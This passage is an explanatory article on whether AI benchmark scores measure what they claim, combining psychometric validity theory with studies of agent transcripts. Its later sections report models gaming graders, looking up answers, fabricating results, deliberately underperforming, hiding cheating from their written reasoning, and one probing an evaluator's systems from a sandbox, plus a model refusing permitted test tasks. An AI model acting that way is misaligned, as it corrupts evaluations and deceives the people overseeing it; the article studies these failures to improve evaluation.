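# Face validity and soft cross-checks for AI benchmarks: transcripts, rankings and the risk of tuning

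## What a benchmark score claims and how the claim can be checked

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Developers run benchmarks to check whether a new model improves on the last one, companies consult the results before they pay for a model, and researchers and officials use them to judge whether a model is dangerous. The results are usually presented as a ranking. People mostly care about the tasks as a way to measure an underlying quality, such as programming skill or a tendency to deceive. Psychologists, who had long faced the same difficulty of measuring qualities indirectly with intelligence and personality tests, call this quality the construct.

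A score can be calculated correctly and still misrepresent the construct the benchmark was designed to measure. One check is to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did on each task, and judge whether the behaviour looks like that construct. Another is to compare the benchmark's ranking with what people already know about the same models from other sources. Neither check proves that the score is valid. Designers who dislike the ranking may also be tempted to keep changing the tasks or the scoring until the expected order appears, and the agreement is then no longer independent evidence.

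### From one task to a score

A hypothetical benchmark measures skill at repairing software with 50 tasks. In one task, the model must fix a function that returns the wrong weekday for dates after 29 February in a leap year. The model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. The model opens the source file, tries the function on a few dates, changes two lines, runs the tests it can see and stops. The scaffold saves the instruction, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results as a transcript, also called a log.

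A grader then scores the repaired code. In this benchmark, the grader is a program that runs ten hidden tests and adds a 1 to the transcript if they all pass or a 0 if any fail. On other benchmarks, it might be a person or a second model. The model gets a 1 for the weekday task and passes 31 of the 50 tasks, so its score is 62%. A rival model scores 54%. A software company sees the two scores and buys the model that scored 62%.

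That story contains at least four inferences, and any of them can be wrong. Their names come from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains his scheme for people who train doctors and nurses.

Scoring turns the performance into a 1, and anyone who relies on that grade assumes it captures what mattered in the performance. A useless repair passes if none of the ten hidden tests uses a leap year. The tests can also fail a good repair by requiring an error message that the instruction never mentioned.

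Generalization means inferring the model's performance on the whole domain of repair tasks from its 31 passes on this sample of 50. The sample has to be fair and big enough. Even with 50 tasks drawn at random, the standard error of a 62% pass rate is about 7 percentage points (the square root of 0.62 × 0.38 / 50), so an 8-point lead over the rival could easily be luck.

Extrapolation means inferring real-world performance from performance on the test. The company's code is older and larger than anything in the benchmark, its bug reports are vague, and its engineers may well run the model in a different scaffold.

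The last step is deciding whether to buy the model. Even if it really is better at repairing the company's code, buying it could be a mistake if it costs four times as much or if repairs were never what slowed the company down. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and its results correlate strongly with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. Levels often rise in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. The test remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Validity therefore depends on how a score is used, and it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the use.

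Kane offered the four inferences "as examples and not as a checklist", as quoted in *The interpretation-use argument*. For AI benchmarks, the list should also include an earlier step, in which the designers decide what "skill at repairing software" means. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, describes this step using a framework from Wallach and colleagues. The designers start with a background concept (everything people associate with repairing software) and narrow it to a systematised concept (say, correcting faults inside a single function). They then build an instrument, the 50 tasks and the grader, which produces measurements. A benchmark can go wrong when the designers narrow the concept, before any model has run.

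### The kinds of validity

The classic terms for kinds of validity come from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Content validity is the extent to which a test's items properly sample the full range of items that interests the tester. The repair benchmark would lack it if all 50 tasks concerned dates. Criterion validity is judged by the correlation between the test score and an independent measure of something the tester wants to know. It is called concurrent validity if that measure is taken at about the same time as the test, and predictive validity if it is taken later, as with the share of the model's repairs that the company's engineers accept over the next quarter.

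When no criterion or universe of content adequately defines a quality, testers have to argue for a test's construct validity from a pattern of indirect evidence. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies show that it correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these results make ambition an unlikely explanation, though no single coefficient settles the question.

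Four years later Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divided the pattern into two parts. Convergent validity is agreement between measures of the same construct that use independent methods. Discriminant validity is the absence of a strong correlation with measures of different constructs, so a test can fail because it correlates too strongly with them. Their classic example is an American test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the matching subtest of mental alertness. The data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was distinct from mental alertness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the same standard to AI, requiring, for instance, that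 a sound evaluation of strategic deception distinguish it from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Campbell and Fiske insisted on independent methods because every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with ratings of honesty but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the correlations reflected the method more than the trait. Two AI benchmarks that use the same scaffold, or the same model as grader, could likewise agree because they share a method, not because they measure the same ability.

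Consistency does not make a score valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, points out that a benchmark can return the same number every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is meant to measure.

### Face validity and its bad name

A test has face validity if it looks, to someone who inspects it, like a measure of the right thing. In 1947 Charles Mosier called the notion "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to demonstrate validity any other way, and Newfields (2002) quotes him with approval in *Challenging the notion of face validity*. Cook and Hatala want to drop the term altogether, and compare trusting superficial appearances to judging a car's speed by its colour. But they add that some people use the term for something closer to judging the speed by the engine size, which they would call content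 validity. The value of such an inspection therefore depends a good deal on what the inspector looks at.

Mosier may also have been less hostile to face validity than his reputation suggests. Karelitz (2013), in *Using Public Opinion to Inform the Validation of Test Scores*, reads him as objecting to the term's vagueness, and notes that he ended by advising anyone who uses the term to describe fully what they mean by it.

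Baruch Nevo's *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) defines face validity as a rating of how suitable an item, a test or a battery of tests is for its intended use. The rater may be a test taker, a nonprofessional user or an interested member of the public, and the rating technique may be absolute or relative. Nevo presented data suggesting that testers can measure face validity validly and reliably. He thought it worth measuring because a test's appearance affects whether people will take it, how hard they try, and what decision makers and courts think of it. These effects are not evidence that the test is suitable for its intended use.

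Karelitz's own survey used Nevo's method on the entrance test for Israeli universities, and 11,665 people answered online. Most disliked the test's content and its time limits, and many doubted that it served its purpose. Yet its scores correlated .46 with first-year university grades, compared with .38 for the school-leaving exams. These findings call for some caution because Karelitz works for the institute that makes the test and only about 16% of the people it emailed replied. Still, if a test can predict tolerably well despite looking bad to its public, a benchmark can presumably look good while measuring something other than what it is meant to measure.

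Face validity here means the judgement, from inspecting an AI benchmark and its results, that the benchmark appears to measure its construct. Psychologists usually judge face validity without the results. For example, Lim (2024), in *A typology of validity*, places the check before any data collection and gives it to people without specialist knowledge. An AI agent's results include its transcripts, which changes what an inspection can find.

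### What transcripts add to the questions

Suppose four models attempt the weekday task, whose instruction any programmer would call fair. The first finds the missing leap-year condition and adds it. The second reproduces the published fix from its training data. The third opens the visible test file and writes special cases for the exact dates in it, which the hidden tests also use. The fourth never reaches the bug because a software package fails to install. The grader records three passes and one failure. Only the first grade is good evidence of skill at repair, and reading the instruction would not reveal this.

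Specialists in educational testing make the same distinction, between evidence based on test content and evidence based on response processes. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace it to the 1999 edition of the American professional standards for testing. Test content is the themes, wording and format of the items, and subject experts usually judge it. Response processes are what test takers do when they answer, and the standards warn of items that people can solve "in ways that were not intended". Evidence about response processes also covers judges, who may apply criteria other than the intended ones. A transcript that includes the grading lets a reader examine both the model and the grader.

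School tests raise the same problem as the memorised fix. Anyone who claims that a test measures higher-order thinking must show that pupils are not simply recalling the answer, according to *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a slide from NAGB, the board that oversees the United States' national school assessments.

Researchers who test people seldom collect such evidence. One review that Padilla and Benítez cite found it in 1.8% of papers on validity. One reason must be the labour of sitting with people and getting them to talk as they work. *Investigating Lay Perceptions of Psychological Measures* (Mason, Pownall and colleagues, 2023) did this with 23 members of the public, each of whom completed one of three widely used questionnaires, on self-esteem, enjoyment of thinking or personality. Participants had trouble interpreting and answering items on all three, although psychologists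 credit the scales with good internal consistency. The sample is small, but a few participants are enough to reveal that an item is confusing.

Agent benchmarks produce a record of the process as a by-product, which is an advantage over testing people. But the record contains only the model's actions and the text it wrote, and recall from memory need not leave a trace in either, so the transcript of a memorised repair may look just like that of one the model worked out. Outsiders may also have no transcripts to read. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the field's focus on benchmark-level totals leaves too little evidence to justify the conclusions people draw from the scores.

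### Soft cross-checks and rank correlation

Another way to check a benchmark is to compare its ranking of the models with a reference ranking, without reading the transcripts. A reference ranking orders the same models using a different source, such as another benchmark or the experience of engineers who have worked with all of them. Here, a soft cross-check means a comparison with a reference ranking in which disagreement prompts an investigation but is never treated as a quantity to minimise.

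Cronbach and Meehl give the best argument for keeping the cross-check soft. They discuss a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, whose makers showed that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. If the two groups had scored the same, the questionnaire's validity would have been in serious doubt. But because attendance and attitude are different things, Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse correspondence and regarded too close a match as a sign that the test was partly invalid. An intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren would also be suspect, because it would measure little except age.

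They also point out that when two tests of the same construct fail to agree as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation cannot show which. Sometimes the reference is wrong. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of stupidity, psychologists believed the test and looked for what had misled the teachers. A new benchmark that contradicts everyone's experience does not yet warrant that trust, but it is worth examining.

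Two statistics are in common use for the amount of agreement. Both equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's rank correlation, for rankings without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Kendall's rank correlation works on pairs of models:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

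Here C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Suppose a benchmark and a reference ranking put five models in the same order, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped.

| Model | Rank on benchmark | Rank in reference | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
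| R | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five models make ten pairs. Nine are in the same order in both rankings and one, Q and R, is not, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The two coefficients measure the same disagreement on different scales, so a ρ from one paper can't be compared directly with a τ from another.

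The number of models also matters. Among ten models, swapping two neighbours gives a ρ of about 0.99 and a τ of about 0.96. With only five, high agreement could plausibly arise by chance. Five of the 120 possible orders have a τ of at least 0.8, so a randomly shuffled list would reach that level about 4% of the time. Neither coefficient depends on where the swap occurs. Swapping P and Q gives the same 0.9 and 0.8 as swapping S and T, though a company that buys only the top model would care only about the first swap.

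### How often benchmark papers make the case

Published evidence of all these kinds is patchy. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers coded each paper on what it set out to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (an average kappa of .524, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

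Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid for its construct. That count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which is the closest thing to a cross-check in the review. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

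*The Benchmark Trap* concludes from such findings that many benchmarks are largely useless, which goes further than the review does. A benchmark may be good even if the paper introducing it never argues for it, though readers of that paper have no way to tell.

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has parts.
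2. Measure only that phenomenon. A strict answer format, for instance, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of formatting.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. Questions from an exam that forbids calculators have conveniently easy numbers, and success on them would not predict success on harder ones.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination, the leaking of test items into training data, by checking for it and keeping some items held out.
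6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, and find out whether the failures come from lacking the ability in question or from something else.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, including how it resembles and differs from existing ones.

The error analysis would use transcripts, and it is easy to skip. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but are less sure that this performance shows "logical reasoning". GSM8K's creators had written the problems from scratch, tested them on human annotators and reported results over several runs, but had not analysed the errors.

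## What reading transcripts has revealed about benchmark scores

An error analysis starts with reading a few transcripts and checking whether each run deserved its grade. Between October 2025 and July 2026, university researchers, two government institutes and the AI company Anthropic published their findings from such checks. Some errors had moved a score by a fraction of a percentage point, and others had halved it.

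### Matching the grade to the run

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends not taking a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts. It says every failure should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent (a model working inside a scaffold) got wrong and why. It also says tasks should be clear enough that two experts, judging separately, would agree on whether a run passed.

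People pay most attention to failures, because they usually turn to the transcripts after a disappointing score. But someone who reads only failures can only correct the score upwards. A fair sample includes randomly chosen passes and failures from every model and from both easy and hard tasks. A few odd-looking runs are also worth adding, such as very long ones or attempts at a task that no model ever passes. When a leading model makes many attempts at a task and fails them all, Anthropic's engineers suspect the task before the model.

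*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a series of questions for judging failed runs on a customer-service benchmark. Most of them would work for other benchmarks. Someone reading a transcript first asks whether the agent broke a written rule or ignored what the user asked for. If it did, the failure is valid. If not, the reader looks for a fault in the benchmark. The answer key may contradict the rules or the data that the tools returned, or it may accept only one reading of an ambiguous request. For a pass, the reader asks whether the agent did the work that the task was supposed to require.

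The last step is to count how often each problem occurs. Suppose someone reads all 50 runs from the earlier repair benchmark example, where the model passed 31 tasks and failed 19. They find code written to fit the visible tests in three passes and five failures. A software package that would not install stopped the model in six failures and no passes.

The three successful shortcuts raised the score, and without them the model has 28 passes, or 56%. The five failed shortcuts did not affect the score, though they might worry someone who plans to use the model. The six blocked runs don't show whether the model could have done those tasks. If it had passed all six, it would have 34 passes, or 68%, so a fair score lies somewhere between 56% and 68%. The original 62% is in the middle of that range, but nobody could have known that from the score alone. The rival's transcripts need the same review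 before anyone compares its 54% with this model's score.

### Four principles

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for reading transcripts. Several of the researchers work for organisations that make transcript-analysis software, so they have a stake in the practice, but the principles apply equally to transcripts read in a text editor.

Anyone reading transcripts should first choose what to test: whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability would carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous. The choice determines how much proof they need. Someone checking whether a coding agent deletes databases needs only a few confirmed incidents. False alarms are easy to rule out by hand, so the main risk is missing a real case. Someone claiming that a behaviour makes success more likely has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases, because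 either can bias the estimate.

The transcripts also have to include enough context to interpret them. A reader can't tell whether a model's unusual approach was a forbidden shortcut without the full instructions, which may be scattered across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's hidden prompt. To judge the grader, the reader needs its input, rule and decision. Kirgis and colleagues say missing context is the most common obstacle.

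The third principle concerns how to label runs. The reader starts with a broad question ("did the agent cheat?") and reads examples to narrow it into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a run shows the behaviour. People then label a sample themselves to check the rubric, preferably with runs that weren't used to write it.

Finally, the reader compares how often the label occurs among passes and among failures before drawing any conclusion about the score. The reader can also calculate a risk ratio, which is the probability of success with the behaviour divided by the probability without it. Showing that the behaviour caused the success requires an experiment.

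*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides data showing why the comparison matters. Some of the same people worked on both papers. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. A language model then labelled 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks, and people checked samples of its labels. In these three, agents must answer questions that require browsing the web (AssistantBench), write programs that carry out scientific calculations (SciCode), and reproduce the results of published papers by running the papers' code (CORE-Bench).

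| Benchmark | Problem | Share of failed runs | Share of passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broke an instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| AssistantBench | Tool error | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| AssistantBench | Blocked by the environment | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | Broke an instruction | 10.5% | 0% |
| SciCode | Tool error | 97.7% | 100% |
| SciCode | Blocked by the environment | 43.8% | 28.0% |
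| CORE-Bench | Broke an instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench | Tool error | 89.7% | 83.9% |
| CORE-Bench | Blocked by the environment | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Tool errors appeared in nearly all the failed SciCode runs and in every successful one, so someone who read only the failures might well blame the tools without good reason. Kapoor and colleagues counted a run as successful if it solved any part of a task, because whole SciCode tasks are so hard. On CORE-Bench, obstacles in the environment, such as software that would not install, look more important, since they were almost four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

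The biggest contrast in the table, on AssistantBench, is the least informative. The ratio between the two columns mostly reflects the definition of a blocked run, because the rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, which can hardly pass. The 56.4% is still useful as a measure of how often the browser or scaffold seems to have crashed.

Risk ratios need similar care. SciCode agents that wrote and passed a test of their own succeeded in 50.2% of runs, against 26.9% for the rest, a ratio of 1.87. Testing may help, or agents may pass their own tests more often on easy problems. Kapoor and colleagues say they cannot tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or just to the next error. Finding out would have required saving the state of each run at the point of failure, correcting the error and replaying the remaining steps, which they did not have the resources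 to do.

### Scores that were too high

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it was implemented, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They divide it into solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the grader without doing the task.

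Contamination usually came through the internet. In Cybench, the agent has to find a secret string in each of a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of these puzzles. CAISI found that three runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3, about 0.3% of the transcripts, succeeded by looking up the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from open-source software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix (0.1%).

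Grader gaming was about as rare on SWE-bench Verified, at 0.2%. All the cases came from o4-mini, which passed five tasks by disabling a check or adding code narrowly tailored to the tests. Gaming was much more common on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through a particular known weakness. In 4.8% of transcripts, the agent instead used a cruder method to produce the required effect, such as an unresponsive server.

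Percentages this small can still change the ranking if the undeserved passes are unevenly distributed among models. CAISI tested five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks and found five such passes for o4-mini, while the same search found none for the other four. Those passes raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

Other users of SWE-bench had reported that agents could copy the official fix from the repository's stored history, a case that Kirgis and colleagues include in their catalogue. CAISI looked for this in its own transcripts and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had seen some later changes, but never the official fix. Anthropic also noticed in its internal tests that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the history left from earlier attempts.

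An agent that finds the correct answer may not use it, so a transcript's reader has to follow the run to the end. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues counted eight cases in which an agent found the correct answer, either in a public copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In two of the three cases they describe, the agent carried on without using it. Their CORE-Bench examples are less ambiguous. Agents that could not get a paper's code to run guessed the result from background knowledge, or typed in plausible numbers and reported them as if the code had produced them.

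The official scaffold for τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, showed agents some worked examples before they started, and some came from the test itself. The models had done nothing wrong, but Kapoor and colleagues threw out all the results from that scaffold. They had discovered the problem only after spending about $1,000 on runs.

Unsuccessful attempts are far more common. CAISI searched the Cybench transcripts of 14 models for guessing and found that every model had tried to guess the secret string at least once, but none had ever guessed correctly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that all five newer models it had tested attempted some forbidden shortcut in its hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute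 tried to cheat*. A configuration mistake by AISI made one evaluation impossible. The model being tested kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

These attempts to cheat did not necessarily raise any score. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the published figures. They also found that models described their own attempts as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention them in their written reasoning. A reader therefore has to judge the agent by its actions, since its commentary may not mention the cheating.

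### Scores that were too low

AISI had found errors in the other direction a year earlier. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) drew on 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long, from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. Staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted what looked wrong. They then used programs, keyword searches and a language model to measure how common each problem was.

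One model, which AISI calls B4, refused to take part in about 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts were each around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same apology. It usually submitted the apology as an answer, and it called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded the refusals as ordinary failures. 31% of another model's transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

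Other models gave up more gradually. They wrote that the task was impossible, asked an imaginary user for help, or wrote long summaries of their progress and stopped calling tools. AISI could not say how many more puzzles these models would have solved with different instructions, but it concluded that B4's score did not show what B4 could do on the tasks it had refused. This matters when a test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. The two newest models rarely gave up in this way, so the problem also distorted the comparison between older and newer models.

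Deliberately wrong answers are harder to spot than refusals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes answered science questions wrongly on purpose, after reasoning that performing too well would count against it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that someone who saw only the answers could not tell this from ignorance.

Missing software and unclear or conflicting instructions can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing missing software packages. AssistantBench's instructions said to return a blank answer if the information could not be found, but the scaffold's instructions said to signal this differently. Some agents followed the scaffold and explained why they were not answering, and the grader marked their explanations wrong.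 Anthropic's guide mentions a Terminal-Bench task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests required a specific location.

Strict grading contributed to the most dramatic correction, in which Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. After the first result, an Anthropic researcher found a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, along with ambiguous instructions and tasks whose results varied too much to reproduce exactly. The higher score came after these problems were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold.

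Changing the scaffold added about 36 points to Opus 4.5's score, while correcting the tasks and grades added about 17. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*, Anthropic's own scaffold, lists the model at 78%, up from 42% with the standard scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 with the standard scaffold, at 51%, but fell behind it with Claude Code, at 42%. The leaderboard's organisers have since declared the benchmark solved, in a note on the page for *CORE-Bench Hard*.

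A grading error can also favour one type of model. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, found that agents in several of its tasks were instructed to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. According to Anthropic, this penalised models like Claude for following the instruction, while models that ignored it got better marks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an obvious interest in this explanation, but a model that stopped at the stated score would have failed.

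### τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues made the most complete study of a single benchmark, τ-Bench Airline. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, designed the benchmark to measure how reliably an agent can handle customer service. In each of its 50 tasks, a language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight. The agent talks to the customer, reads and updates a database, and has to follow a written policy. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all in the same simple scaffold.

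The usual score on this benchmark is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. It is a demanding measure. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues estimate it from recorded runs with the formula

pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

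where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs of task i, cᵢ is how many of them passed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For each task, the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the recorded ones all passed. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks ten times each, and k is 5.

| Task | Passes in 10 runs | C(c, 5) / C(10, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 252/252 = 1 |
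| B | 9 | 126/252 = 0.5 |
| C | 8 | 56/252 ≈ 0.22 |
| D | 4 | 0/252 = 0 |

The agent passed 31 of its 40 runs, or 78%, but its pass^5, the average of the last column, is about 43%. If task D has a faulty answer key and the evaluator drops it, pass^5 rises to 57%. A single bad task can therefore lower pass^5 a lot, because an agent that passes it only occasionally gets no credit for it.

Two language models helped to look for flawed tasks, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50:

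- In nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by expecting the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel.
- Eight had ambiguous instructions. One did not specify which reservation the customer wanted to cancel, and in others the simulated customer wandered off the script.
- Eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, a mismatch between data types made the grader reject the correct actions.

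Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Exactly half of the tasks were removed, so the average on that half must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0, or 1.6%, which means agents almost never passed a flawed task five times out of five.

After finishing their own analysis, Kirgis and colleagues learned that researchers at Amazon had already checked the same tasks by hand and flagged 24 of them. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, flagging 20 and clearing 21. Even careful readers disagreed on the other nine, almost a fifth of the total, but both teams found roughly half of the benchmark defective.

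The doubling came from dropping tasks rather than repairing them, so nobody knows how the agents would do on corrected versions. The correction was also likely to raise scores, because the search started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and readers were asked only about failed runs. Tasks that agents passed undeservedly could easily have stayed in.

The flaws probably barely changed the models' ranking. If nearly every model scores close to zero on half the tasks, removing those tasks roughly doubles every model's score. Comparing the ranking with a reference ranking would then have missed the flaws, but a few hours of reading transcripts would have revealed them. The flaws may have mattered little to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best, but a company deciding whether any of the models was reliable enough to talk to customers would have badly underestimated them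 all.

Kirgis and colleagues then asked whether a good score meant an agent was ready for real customers, who will try to talk it into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A language model read these runs and recorded how often the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Persuasion resistance is one minus that rate.

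Some models with similar scores differed sharply in how often they gave in to customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The benchmark penalizes giving in and getting the booking wrong equally, but the difference matters to an airline because customers soon learn which agents give refunds to anyone who insists. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some capable-looking models would "degrade catastrophically" with hostile users. That prediction is based on 13 tasks and a simulated customer and is probably too strong, but the difference between the models is a good reason to test for this weakness before deployment.

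### Would better benchmarks make reading unnecessary?

Much of this looks like an argument for building benchmarks properly. If the answer key for τ-Bench Airline had been right, nobody would have needed transcripts to find its errors. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that tasks are getting longer and more open-ended, and that even rigorous designers cannot foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

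The case for reading transcripts is stronger for shortcuts than for plain mistakes. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, a worked answer that passes all the graders, which would probably have exposed many of the τ-Bench errors before any agent ran. But a reference solution doesn't show what an agent will do with an internet connection. Reading transcripts can also help improve a benchmark's design, because designers can only close the loopholes they know about. A later version of CVE-Bench closed several.

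Another objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still shown some ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how it works. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed if its surroundings changed slightly. An agent that finds the solution to a hacking puzzle on a website has done something clever, but the same method won't work against a system that nobody has written about.

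Failures with the same score can also differ greatly in the harm they cause. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a web agent gets a zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details. After a joint international testing exercise, AISI reported that assessing how an agent reaches an outcome is as important as assessing the outcome itself, partly because the agent's reasoning can reveal unsafe intentions even when no harm follows.

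A person can read a transcript to check whether a grade was fair without making the agent's steps part of the grade. This is compatible with the advice of Anthropic's engineers, who prefer to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took. They found that graders requiring particular steps in a particular order fail good solutions that the designers had not thought of.

That judgement can be hard. In one of their examples, from a successor to τ-Bench, Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected answer. The agent deserved to pass if the benchmark is meant to measure service to customers, but the failure looks fair if it is meant to measure compliance with the airline's wishes. Reading transcripts can't settle this, because the designers have to decide what the benchmark should measure.

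### How common the flaws are

These cases don't show how often benchmark scores are wrong, because people tend to look where they already suspect a problem and publish when they find one. Kirgis and colleagues built their catalogue from hundreds of transcripts on prominent benchmarks and from other groups' reports, which is a good way to learn what can go wrong, but not how often. It would be a mistake to conclude from τ-Bench Airline that half of all benchmark tasks are broken, or from CAISI's SWE-bench figures that cheating hardly matters.

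The percentages measure different things. The τ-Bench figure is a share of tasks, CAISI's figures are shares of transcripts in which cheating succeeded, and the 14.1% for GPT-5.4 is a share of runs in which the model tried to cheat. CAISI and AISI both present their figures as lower bounds because their searches may have missed cases. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and AISI found no clear trend in attempted cheating as models became more capable, so these rates are a poor basis for estimating those of newer models.

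A random sample of transcripts from one benchmark would give a proper estimate for that benchmark, and AISI's staff list the lack of such a procedure among their study's weaknesses. But a precise estimate takes many transcripts. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds that all of them deserved their grade, the true share of undeserved passes could still be almost 10% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean transcripts, some as long as a short book. Thirty transcripts are enough to discover a broken tool that affects half the runs, but they would almost certainly have missed the handful of undeserved passes that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified. This is one reason these groups had language models do so much of the reading.

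## How reliably automated tools find benchmark flaws in transcripts

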